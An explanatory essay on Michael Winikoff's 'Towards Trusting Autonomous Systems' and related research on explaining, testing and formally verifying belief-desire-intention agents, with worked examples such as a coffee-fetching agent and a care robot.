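# Michael Winikoff's "Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems": what people need before they can trust an autonomous system

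## What did Winikoff say people need before they trust an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is software, or a machine controlled by software, that can make decisions and act on them without a human approving each one. Self-driving cars and drones are familiar examples, but nursing robots, personal assistants and smart homes are also autonomous systems. None of them needs general intelligence. Trust matters because a person who gets into a self-driving car, or leaves a parent in the care of a nursing robot, is letting the system make decisions that could cause harm.

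*Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2018) names three things people need before they can trust an autonomous system: a way to get compensation when the system does harm, a system that can explain its decisions, and strong assurance that it behaves as it should. Winikoff, a computer scientist, wrote the paper for the 2017 workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS). It sets out a research agenda and reports no experimental results.

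Winikoff worked at the University of Otago in New Zealand from 2008 to 2019 and then moved to Victoria University of Wellington, according to the university's staff profile, *Professor Michael Winikoff*. He says he is best known for Prometheus, a method for designing agent-based software. He approaches trust as an engineer, and much of the paper is about what a designer would have to build into an autonomous system.

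### Beliefs, goals and plans

Winikoff mostly works on BDI agents. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are the outcomes it is meant to bring about, and its goals are the desires it is actively pursuing. Intentions are the plans it has committed to. A programmer writes a library of plans in advance and specifies the goal each plan serves and the conditions under which it applies. As it runs, the agent takes in new events, updates its beliefs, picks an applicable plan for a goal and carries out the next step. If a plan fails, the agent can usually try another.

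A goal tree presents the same knowledge in a diagram. For example, a home-care robot might have the goal of dealing with a fall. That goal has two sub-goals, both required, which are to find out how the person is and to get help. The "get help" sub-goal has two alternatives. The robot calls an ambulance if it believes that the person is unresponsive, and otherwise it phones a relative. The lowest level of the tree consists of actions, such as dialling a number. If somebody later asks why the robot called an ambulance, the tree can be used to explain that it was trying to get help and believed that the person was unresponsive. According to the University of Otago's *Trustable Autonomous Systems*, a profile of Winikoff's research, this is one route to explanations that people can easily understand, since the software uses concepts modelled on human decision-making.

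### The question and its limits

In his 2017 paper, Winikoff asks, "In what situations will humans (appropriately) trust autonomous systems?" He holds the task and its setting fixed, including how much damage a bad decision could do, and asks what else must be true for people to trust the system appropriately. Trust is appropriate when people come to trust systems that deserve it and distrust those that don't, so a designer who only makes people more trusting has not solved the problem. The same idea recurs in later research. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, describes trust that users calibrate to what a system can do, so that they neither overtrust nor mistrust it.

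Winikoff looks at trust from the individual's standpoint for three reasons. A society's policies depend on what its members think, though he notes that some members' views count more than others. Individuals are also more familiar than societies, and so easier to analyse. Most importantly, he says, researchers can run surveys and experiments with individuals to test what people need before they trust a system.

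Winikoff's paper does not cover human-level AI or superintelligence, and Winikoff (2017) argued against fears of machines surpassing their makers in an opinion piece that October. It also leaves out effects on employment, on the ground that they need social rather than technological solutions. The paper assumes that autonomy is acceptable for the use in question. He suggests that it may not be acceptable for software to hand down prison sentences, and he sees a strong case for banning autonomous weapons. But he allows that people might come to accept sentencing software in some courtrooms if it proved more consistent and less biased than human judges.

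Finally, the paper excludes systems that learn and change over time. Checks made at design time may no longer hold for such a system, and it may pick up biases that nobody built in. Excluding these systems makes the rest of the argument much easier, because an engineer can analyse a fixed program once and expect the analysis to stay true.

### The three prerequisites

Winikoff argues that people need recourse because even a well-engineered autonomous system will sometimes fail, and anyone who insisted on perfection would never trust one. If injured people can count on compensation, it is reasonable to trust a system that is very good but imperfect. They could sue the manufacturer, but Winikoff is at least as interested in insurance. He imagines a scheme for autonomous cars that covers pedestrians, cyclists, passengers and other drivers, and points to New Zealand's national scheme, which automatically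 insures every resident and visitor for personal injury. He goes no further into how recourse should work, which he regards as a social and legal matter.

Explanation, the second prerequisite, means that a person can ask the system why it made a particular decision and get a comprehensible answer, perhaps in the form of a conversation. Winikoff argues that people need this because correct behaviour is not always obviously correct. In an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, he gives the example of software that assigns rescuers to places and tasks in a disaster-relief operation. An assignment may look odd to the rescuer who receives it but be right for the operation as a whole, and Winikoff thinks the rescuer is unlikely to trust it without an explanation.

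Winikoff draws evidence from research on medical expert systems, programs that advised doctors by applying specialists' knowledge. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing, and the other 61, all connected with Stanford's medical school, had not. The questionnaire included 15 demands a doctor might make of a computer consultant, and the answers gave each demand a score between −2 (unimportant) and +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, followed by portability, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45.

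These doctors wanted reasons but did not insist on perfection. Over half of them had signed up for a computing course, which might have skewed the sample, but Teach and Shortliffe found no differences between subgroups on this part of the questionnaire. The larger problem is that they asked what would make an advice program acceptable to a doctor, who reads the advice and can reject it. An explanation helps the doctor make that decision, but an autonomous system has usually acted before anyone can ask for a reason. None of the 15 statements concerned ordinary competence, such as being right as often as a good specialist. The doctors could say that they did not need an infallible machine, but Teach and Shortliffe did not ask them to choose between a reliable program that gives no explanations and a less reliable one that does.

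Winikoff also draws on D. P. Stormont's 2008 work on robots in hazardous places, where people worry less about the machine breaking down than about it doing something unexpected. Teach and Shortliffe wanted programs to reason as much like physicians as possible, but Stormont saw a benefit in letting software find solutions that would not occur to a human. Winikoff's rescue example fits Stormont's view, and it supports Winikoff's argument better than Teach and Shortliffe's work does.

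The third prerequisite is verification and validation, which means gaining assurance that a system behaves as it should. Developers usually do this by testing, but Winikoff argues that testing cannot provide that assurance for autonomous systems, because they can behave in too many different ways. Suppose an agent's goal tree has five sub-goals to achieve in turn, with three alternative plans for each. That gives 3⁵ = 243 ways through the tree. If the agent can switch to another plan when one fails, trying each plan at most once, a sub-goal can succeed at the first attempt in 3 ways, at the second in 6 and at the third in 6. That makes 15 ways for each sub-goal and 15⁵ = 759,375 ways for the whole tree to succeed, even though the program is tiny and the count excludes runs that end in failure.

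Winikoff therefore called for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds in every possible run of a system. The University of Otago profile gives an example of such a property: a nursing robot that detects an incapacitated person will always seek medical help at once, whatever else it is doing. In 2017, Winikoff judged that these methods could handle only small systems.

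The prerequisites support one another. A person who seeks compensation has to show what went wrong, and the system's explanation of its actions supplies part of the evidence. Recourse covers the failures that remain after verification. Building a program with explicit goals and plans helps with both explanation and verification, because explanations can refer to those goals and plans and a verifier can examine them.

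### Human values as an optional extra

Winikoff adds a fourth element, value-based reasoning, which he says is not essential. The system explicitly represents human values, such as safety, privacy or autonomy, and uses them to choose between courses of action. His example is a system that looks after an elderly person with dementia who wants to go for a walk. Walking is healthy, and going out respects the person's wishes, but going alone may not be safe. If the risk of getting lost is high, the system should either keep the person at home or arrange for company. In the version for The Conversation, the system might also inform a relative or carer, though privacy may limit whom it can tell.

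Representing values helps with two of the prerequisites. Winikoff conjectures that a computational model of the relevant values could be a basis for higher-level, more human-oriented explanations. And an engineer can't prove that a system takes ethics into account without some representation of ethics. Representing values remains optional because it will not always be feasible. In an emergency, a car has noisy sensors, imperfect control and no time, and it cannot predict what other road users will do, so Winikoff doubts that it could work out the ethically best outcome by weighing consequences.

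Winikoff's August 2017 article in The Conversation gives a different list. Both lists include explanations and recourse, but the article's third prerequisite is human values, which the paper calls optional. Verification, which the paper calls essential, appears only in a passage on regulation and certification, where Winikoff reports that others have argued that trust requires it. The difference is no doubt partly a matter of audience, since dementia care is easier to read about than formal proof. The article is also franker about where its list comes from. Winikoff writes that the experiments that would settle the matter "have not yet been performed" and that the prerequisites are "effectively educated guesses". The paper more mildly describes its three prerequisites as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and asks for experiments to find out what is missing.

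### Are they really necessary?

Winikoff can defend the claim that appropriate trust in an autonomous system requires verification, explanations and recourse if something goes wrong. Trust in general plainly doesn't require them, since people trust machines all the time without them. He grants that people may trust their lives to systems that nobody has adequately verified, but calls this "a case of excessive, and inappropriate, trust".

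If appropriate trust follows merit, recourse shouldn't affect it, because a car is just as good in a country without accident insurance. Recourse changes how much a person stands to lose by trusting wrongly, and so their willingness to take the chance. Winikoff could answer that people trust the machine, the manufacturer and the law together, and that this arrangement doesn't deserve trust if it leaves injured people without help. That matches the ordinary sense of trust, but it widens the definition to include the merit of a system's surroundings.

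A harder challenge to explanation is that good evidence of performance might be enough for trust without it. Winikoff cites a 2011 meta-analysis of trust between people and robots, which found that the robot's performance mattered most. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust precisely enough to test whether it depends on performance. In that paper, people trust an AI model when they believe it can keep to some "contract", such as making accurate predictions or treating races equally, and accept the risk that it won't. Their trust is warranted only if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. An experimenter can test this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If the trust came from a polished interface instead, it won't change.

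Jacovi and colleagues' definition is stricter than Winikoff's. If someone trusts a safe car because the dashboard looks expensive, that trust meets Winikoff's definition because the car deserves it. Jacovi and colleagues would call the trust unwarranted, even though the car never fails.

They then describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model actually reaches its decisions and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. It can rest on an expert's opinion, the model's record in use or well-chosen tests. If they are right, a person can have warranted trust in a system that explains nothing. Explanation and evaluation then look like alternative routes to trust, whereas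 Winikoff requires both.

Winikoff's best reply is that a track record supports trust only in the kinds of cases it covers. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point. They describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation scheme, which fails if the test cases do not resemble later cases, if conditions change, or if the measure misses what people care about. An autonomous system that has hundreds of thousands of possible runs and operates in a changing world is likely to meet cases that nobody tested. Proofs help, but only with the properties that somebody thought to write down. Some of these properties can come from existing laws and guidelines, such as the rules that pilots follow, but Winikoff observes that these may omit constraints that seem obvious to humans, such as not accelerating harder than the human body can tolerate. An explanation may expose a mistake that neither the tests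 nor the proofs covered.

The reply works for new systems, rare situations and grave consequences, but it does not establish that every autonomous system must explain itself. Even the rescuer with the odd assignment could do without a reason, given a long enough record of how often such assignments had turned out right. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning about a task looks like gains no intrinsic trust from an explanation, however simple, and may have to rely on an expert who can judge the reasoning. This fits poorly with Winikoff's choice of the individual's viewpoint, since the person who needs the explanation may not be the person who needs to trust the system.

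Winikoff has since spoken about newer kinds of AI. His slides for a 2021 talk, *AI myths & misperceptions*, list deep learning's strengths and weaknesses, with "explanation" and "guarantees", each followed by a question mark, under the heading "ugly". In November 2025 he gave an industry talk, *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, on lessons for "agentic" systems, the current name for AI that pursues tasks by itself.

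## How can an agent choose by human values and explain its choice?

Winikoff ended his 2017 paper's discussions of values and explanations with lists of research questions. He asked which values an agent should represent, how it should reason about them alongside its ordinary decision-making, and whether those values would make its explanations easier to follow. He also asked what kinds of reason people find helpful, whether a dialogue works better than a single answer, what an agent has to store to explain itself, and how much people can learn just by watching what it does. He and others have since built methods that answer many of the "how" questions, but the choice of values is still largely up to the designer.

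### Choosing a meal

In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues gave a BDI agent a way to use human values when it chooses between plans. Winikoff cited this work in the trust paper as an initial answer to some of his questions. Programmers usually settle such choices in advance, for instance by ranking the plans by priority. That works for an agent with one kind of task, but a companion robot for an elderly person has many, and the same values ought to guide all of them. For example, someone who is trying to lose weight for their health may still eat cake on their birthday, but health is also a reason to walk to the shop for it rather than drive.

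The model draws on the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that people share a basic set of values but rank them differently. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values support each other and opposite values, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict.

In the agent, each value v has a target, T(v), and a current level, S(v). The level falls over time if nothing promotes the value, much as a person who has gone without coffee wants it more and more. The current importance of the value is

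CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

where sal(v, g), the salience, is how much the value matters to the goal g, and f converts the shortfall from the target into urgency. Cranefield and colleagues use f(x) = (max{x, 0})². A value that has reached its target therefore has no urgency at all, and a shortfall of 80 counts sixteen times as much as a shortfall of 20.

The programmer also marks plans and actions in the goal tree with how much they raise or lower each value. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination of choices within a set of rules, then finds the route through the tree that leaves the lowest total importance across all the values. It has to consider the whole tree at once because the choices depend on one another. For example, an agent that has chosen toast can't then collect a pizza.

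In the worked example, a robot orders and serves a meal. The values are health, wealth, sustainability and "desire" (how much the user wants the food). The robot can serve toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local shop, or pizza from a multinational that Cranefield and colleagues call "evil" because it is cheaper but less sustainable. Each meal would make the following changes.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum |
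|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | +28 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | +14 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The figures for local pizza are averages, because the robot doesn't know the weather. The weather has a 50% chance of being good enough to walk to the shop. Walking adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, while driving adds 7 to sustainability and nothing to health. Eating the pizza then takes 5 off health.

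If all four values are equally important, the agent chooses the frozen meal, which matches the sums. If wealth overrides everything else, it chooses toast. Cranefield and colleagues also report that it chooses evil pizza when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter. But the frozen meal is both cheaper and healthier than evil pizza, so the agent can choose evil pizza only if the user's desire for it also counts for a good deal more than health, a condition they don't mention.

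Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose local pizza in their main example, but by their formula and printed numbers it should have chosen a frozen meal. Every target is 100, the saliences are equal, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The solver is supposed to choose the option with the lowest sum of squared shortfalls. A frozen meal would leave shortfalls of 0, 40, 27 and 65, for a total of 6,554. The total is 7,641 for toast, 9,521 for local pizza and 11,150 for evil pizza. Local pizza is even slightly worse than no meal, which has a total of 9,300. Either the printed numbers contain a mistake or the program did not follow the formula. This doesn't invalidate the method, but it is awkward because one of the advantages that Cranefield and colleagues see in values is that they make decisions relatively simple to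 explain.

A bigger worry is that the designer has to set the numbers by hand. The designer must decide that a frozen meal is worth 15 points of sustainability, that a point of sustainability is comparable to a point of health, and how quickly each level falls. The targets stay fixed for the life of the agent, although a user who has just had a heart attack would presumably want a higher health target.

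Cranefield and colleagues also require that opposing values never be important at the same time. They say this reflects how people behave, but it excludes some of the cases where an agent most needs help, such as Winikoff's dementia example, where autonomy and safety are both very important.

The solver handled the meal problem in under a quarter of a second. Cranefield and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether the method scales up and how an agent could use its values to explain what it did.

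### Why bad coffee?

Winikoff took up explanation in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), written with Galina Sidorenko and two of his co-authors from the pizza paper, Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum. The paper starts from how people explain themselves. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, people who give reasons for what they did mention desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing expresses a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. Someone might say that they went to the café because they wanted coffee (a desire), had money on them (a belief) and like the café's coffee better than the office's (a valuing). A BDI agent already has beliefs and desires, so it lacks only valuings.

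Winikoff and colleagues supply them by labelling each option in the goal tree with its qualities and giving the agent preferences among those qualities. This is simpler than the pizza model because it has no targets and no levels that fall over time.

In their example, the agent is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The kitchen coffee is free but bad, and the machine requires a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has good, free coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only if Ann is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. Jo cares most about quality, then about money, then about distance.

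Suppose Jo goes to the shop and somebody asks why. The method works through the goal tree and a record of what Jo did. Wherever Jo had a choice, it collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and Jo's preference for the chosen option over any others still open. If Ann is out and a staff card is available, the answer is that Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If Ann is in, the answer is that Jo had money and preferred the shop's coffee to both the kitchen's and Ann's.

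The method then adds three other kinds of reason. The first is the goals above the action in the tree, except those that only offer a choice, because "I wanted shop coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee". The second is the action's purpose, such as paying in order to get the coffee. The third is earlier failures. If Jo walked to Ann's office but Ann had just left for a meeting, the failed attempt becomes one of the reasons for going to the shop.

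Another algorithm turns all this into English that is stilted but clear enough, such as the statement that the shop option "has the best quality of coffee". It can also explain a choice that goes against the agent's main preference. For example, the explanation might be that the agent chose the kitchen's poorer coffee, even though quality mattered most, because it was cheaper and closer.

Earlier work by Maaike Harbers used fixed patterns, such as giving the goal directly above an action and the belief that allowed it. "I wanted coffee and Ann was in her office" follows this pattern. It is short but leaves out why Jo didn't go somewhere else, which may be what the listener wants to know. The valuings help explain that choice, and people in two surveys tended to prefer explanations that included them. The explanation still covers only the agent's preferences. A user can learn from it that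 quality came before price, but not why the designer ranked them that way or whether to agree with the ranking.

### "Why this instead of that?"

Collecting every reason makes explanations long. In 2017, Winikoff had already noted that his rules for helping programmers find bugs gave explanations that were complete but harder to understand. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) proposes using the question itself to shorten explanations. People who ask "why did you do X?" often mean "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is an alternative they have in mind, called the foil. The 2026 paper cites the 2017 one to support the idea that explanations help people develop appropriate trust.

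He returns to the coffee example. This time the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had enough money for the shop, but Ann was out. The action of fetching the card is called getOwnCard, and the full answer to "why did you do getOwnCard?" has six reasons:

- The agent wanted to get kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
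- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

All six reasons are true and played a part. But suppose someone asks, "why did you do getOwnCard instead of getOthersCard?", where getOthersCard means borrowing a colleague's card. Both actions are ways of getting a card for the kitchen machine, so the person isn't asking why the agent went to the kitchen. The method finds the lowest point in the tree above both actions, which is the choice of whose card to use, and discards the reasons that belong to earlier choices. These are the desire for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it to borrowing one.

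The method also drops the conditions that earlier actions needed. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving no more information than the listener needs. He assumes that a person who asks about X found everything before X unsurprising.

How much this shortens the explanation depends on the foil. If the person had asked why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the two courses of action would have split at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules would have kept all six reasons. That includes Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing the kitchen over the shop. If the person doesn't name a foil, the method considers every valid one and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them, which in the coffee example again means all six.

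To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five branches below each goal. He based these settings on a published tree from an earlier experiment. For every action in every tree, his program created a run in which the agent performed that action, then compared the lengths of the full explanation and the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. As full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two less artificial trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

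This makes sense, because a full explanation adds reasons at each level of the tree, while a contrastive one skips the levels that the action and the foil share. So the method should work for larger agents than the one in the coffee example. But the conditions in the random trees were meaningless labels, and the test only counted reasons, so it can't show whether the shorter explanations left out reasons a listener would have wanted to hear.

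### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

A person may see that a robot did something odd but not know which of their own assumptions was wrong, so they may not know what to ask. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) treat explanation as a search for the point where the human and the agent disagree. Each has its own version of what the agent perceived, what it believed and which plans it had. The dialogue starts with an action that did or did not happen, then moves to the plan behind the action, the beliefs that triggered the plan, and whatever produced those beliefs.

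In one example, a Mars rover is supposed to drive to a waypoint and then on to a site where it will drill for a sample, but it stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it didn't drive on. The rover asks why the human expected it to, and the human names a plan that applies when the rover is at the waypoint, has the goal of reaching the site and believes that the terrain is safe. The rover agrees that it was at the waypoint and had the goal, but not that the terrain was safe. When the human asks about the terrain, the rover replies that it had perceived it was no longer safe. The human learns what they had missed without needing an account of the whole mission.

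Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will lead to the cause, which is either a plan that one side doesn't know about, a difference over which plan has priority, or a difference in what the agent perceived.

The proofs assume that both sides apply the rules correctly and forget nothing, which is hard for a human. In the researchers' examples, the "human" was a second program. They chose these examples from a large number of generated dialogues because the examples made intuitive sense. Many of the other dialogues digressed into points that nobody disputed. Their remedy is a strategy in which each side asks "why?" only about things it disagrees with.

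A more basic difficulty is that the human needs some idea of the agent's plans to dispute them. An engineer will have that idea, but a nursing robot's patient probably won't. Dennis and Oren cite Winikoff's work on debugging and an early version of the coffee paper but not the trust paper, so they address his question about dialogue but didn't take it from him. Winikoff names their dialogue model as one way to make contrastive explanations interactive.

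### Keeping a record of each decision

All these methods need an accurate record of what the agent did and what it believed at the time. Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024), in *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, argue that developers should build this record-keeping into an agent from the start, and offer a template called TriQPAN (trigger, query, process, action and notify). When something triggers a decision, the agent looks up what it knows, works out what to do, acts, and notifies its other parts of what it has done. It then stores a record of these steps, which another program can search later to answer a user's question.

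Rodriguez and Thangarajah built the template into SARL, a programming language for agents, so that goal-based agents written in it keep these records automatically. One of their three demonstrations is Winikoff's coffee example. To their knowledge, his method had existed only as prototypes for testing the algorithms, not as part of any agent programming language. They don't cite the trust paper, but their work is directly relevant to his question about what an agent has to store.

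In 2017, Winikoff considered writing a separate model just for explanations and warned that it might not match the agent's actual reasoning. A record that the agent makes as it decides is less likely to have that problem. But a long-running system will produce an enormous number of records, and somebody still has to write software that finds the few that matter and puts them into words. Rodriguez and Thangarajah leave most of that work to future research.

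### Explaining an agent from the outside

Sometimes an agent's plans or records are unavailable because the developer keeps them secret, or because the agent learned its behaviour by trial and error and has no written plans. Winikoff mentioned in 2017 that one could explain a system purely from its observed behaviour, but thought this would provide too little information. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues try this approach in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024). Their method requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside, and they class Winikoff's later explanation methods among those that do.

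A policy graph is a network that describes an agent's behaviour, in which the points are situations and the links are actions with their probabilities. To build one, an observer chooses a set of simple descriptions that reduce each situation to a short list of facts. A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and what happens next. People could use earlier policy graphs to answer questions such as "when do you do this?", but only in terms of the immediate situation, because the graphs contained no goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the observer propose desires that the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and calculate from the graph how strongly the agent seems to intend each one at any moment. They can then answer "what do you want to do now?", "how do you plan to do it?" and "why would you take this action?". In the follow-up *Policy Graphs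 and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) suggest that such explanations could be useful to other agents as well as to people.

An observer attributes the beliefs and intentions in these explanations to the agent, and people are quick to see purposes where there are none. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this danger and respond by measuring how reliably an explanation matches the agent's behaviour and how much of the behaviour it makes understandable. These two goals tend to conflict, since a simpler account is easier to follow but may be misleading, and the user can adjust the balance between them. If an explanation scores poorly, the observer may have guessed the wrong desires or described the situations badly, or the agent may be behaving irrationally. The only way to find out is to revise the guesses and try again.

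## How can a system's behaviour be assured, and who pays when it does harm?

Assurance has to cover everything an agent might do, including in situations nobody has seen yet, whereas an explanation covers what the agent has already done.

### Why testing falls short

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the paths through BDI programs. A path is one complete run, including any actions that fail. When an agent can try another plan after a failure, even a single goal with two one-action plans can succeed in four ways and fail in two.

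The table shows how fast the numbers grow as the tree gets deeper, when every goal has two plans and every plan above the lowest level has two sub-goals.

| Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Successful paths without retrying | Successful paths with retrying | Failed paths with retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

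A tester running one path per second would need about 200,000 years to test all the successful paths in the last row. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

These trees are artificially regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a real one, a 57-goal program that managed business processes at the carmaker Daimler. Daimler's developers had written ten test scenarios for it. With retrying, the program had between about a trillion and 300 million trillion successful paths, depending on how many actions Winikoff and Cranefield assumed in each of the lowest plans.

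An agent that never retried would be easier to test but would fail far more often. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated failure rates for trees with four levels of goals, three plans for each goal and three sub-goals for each plan above the lowest level. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, an agent that never retries fails 98% of the time, while one that retries fails less than 1% of the time. Because the retrying agent fails so rarely, testers will seldom see its failures, even though it has more ways to fail than to succeed.

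The huge numbers come from the strict requirement that tests cover every path. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) tried a looser standard, under which the tests must take every branch of the program at least once. The 62-action tree then needs only 141 tests, which is manageable. But software engineers generally regard branch coverage as a bare minimum, and it suits agents poorly because an agent's earlier actions affect what happens next. Suppose a robot fails to carry a tray through a doorway, leaves it on the floor and switches to another plan. A test that starts the second plan in a tidy room covers the right branch but doesn't check whether the plan works with a tray on the floor.

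A sensible developer would run more than 141 tests but far fewer than six trillion. Even testing every path wouldn't prove the program correct, because the same path can give different results with different data.

### Checking every run at once

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a property, and determines whether any possible run of the system would violate the property. If none would, the developer has a proof that the system, as described, satisfies the property. Otherwise the checker produces a counterexample, a step-by-step account of a run that violates it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), which Winikoff co-wrote, counts counterexamples among the method's main strengths because they show developers where to look for the mistake.

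If a thousand paths lead an agent to the same situation, with the same beliefs and the same plans left to try, the checker examines that situation only once, because what can happen next is the same each time. But the number of situations also grows quickly. An agent with 30 beliefs, each true or false, has over a billion possible combinations of them.

Winikoff's 2017 paper suggests three ways to reduce the work of verification. The first, from Michael Fisher and colleagues, is to verify the agent's decision making separately from its sensors and motors, which engineers can test by ordinary means, including simulation. The second is slicing, in which a tool removes code that doesn't affect the property being proved. For example, a developer who wants to prove that a care robot always reports a fall may be able to leave out the code for watching television with its owner. The third is to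 verify sub-goals separately and combine the results. One proof might show that a robot will get help if its battery is charged, and another would then have to show that the battery is charged. The goal tree seems a natural place to divide the program, but Winikoff left open whether this would work.

When the decisions are verified separately, the proof covers only what the agent does given its beliefs. If a camera fails to detect a fall, a robot whose decisions have been verified will still do nothing.

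In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) build the same separation into a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next, and neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. If developers write the agent in the Gwendolen language, they can verify it with a tool that checks the code the robot will run, rather than a simplified model that might omit something. They could check, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, though a rover with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property without getting there.

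The design would also let a safety inspector ask the rover why it can't go to a spot too close to a waste drum. The agent would try out the instruction without moving and report what prevented the rover from carrying it out. This checks one instruction at a time, so it is closer to testing than to proof. Luckcuck and colleagues left building such a system to future work.

Many newer agents reverse this arrangement. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes the decisions, and conventional code carries them out. The model checker then has no library of plans to examine. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing these agents, notes that counting their paths exactly is generally impractical and that an open-ended agent may have infinitely many, so it estimates the total with a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If testers have seen 50 different paths,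 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimate is 50 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 70, so the tests have covered about 71% of the estimated total.

An estimate like this may be useful to a tester, but a proof has to cover the paths nobody has seen. Engineers can still analyse any fixed code around the language model. They might prove, for example, that the code never makes a payment without a person's approval, whatever the model proposes. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model's proposals will be sensible.

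### Where do the properties come from?

"Do not harm people" is too vague for a model checker, and a designer who just lists more precise properties may forget an important one. In 2017 Winikoff called for a systematic way to derive these properties, and *Towards Deriving Verification Properties* (Winikoff, 2019) sketched one.

The designer starts with a tenet, a general requirement in plain English, and negates it. "Do not harm" becomes "harm", and the designer asks how this particular system could cause it. The designer then makes the answers more specific, using domain knowledge (facts about the system's users and surroundings) where possible and the system's goal tree otherwise. If neither helps, the designer adds a missing goal or looks for more facts. The designer repeats this until every answer is precise enough to write in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols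 for time. Each answer is now a specific way to violate the tenet, so the designer negates them all to get the properties the system must satisfy.

Winikoff's example is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. One branch of the derivation goes like this:

1. The tenet is "do not harm", so the starting point is "harm".
2. The robot's goals include keeping the person healthy and keeping them safe. The person comes to harm if the robot fails at either.
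3. Staying healthy requires enough food, enough drink and the right medication. The person isn't kept healthy if any of these is missing.
4. Not having enough food means having fewer than three meals a day.
5. The person is forgetful and will miss a meal without a reminder. Failing to remind them about breakfast, lunch or dinner is therefore a way of harming them.
6. This is specific enough to write in temporal logic, and negating it gives the property to check.

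The property is:

□(time(X) → (eating(X) ∨ ○remind(X)))

X stands for breakfast, lunch or dinner. □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then", ∨ means "or", and ○ means "at the next moment". The formula means "At every moment, if it is time for meal X, then the person is eating meal X or, at the next moment, the robot reminds them to eat."

The other branches produce similar properties. If the person has not drunk anything for two hours, the robot must remind them every 15 minutes until they do. If they leave the house, the robot must follow them or inform someone. It must also raise the alarm in an emergency or if their condition gets worse.

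The value of the proof depends on the steps used to derive the formula. A robot can satisfy the meal property even if its owner ignores every reminder and goes hungry. Winikoff's domain knowledge includes a rule that a reminder always works. He admits this rule is too strong and suggests using probabilities instead.

The medication property has a worse problem. It requires every medicine the robot has issued to be the same as every medicine the doctor has prescribed. A robot that never issues medicine satisfies this, although "no medication" was one of the dangers Winikoff wanted to exclude. And if the doctor has prescribed two medicines, a robot that correctly issues either one violates the property.

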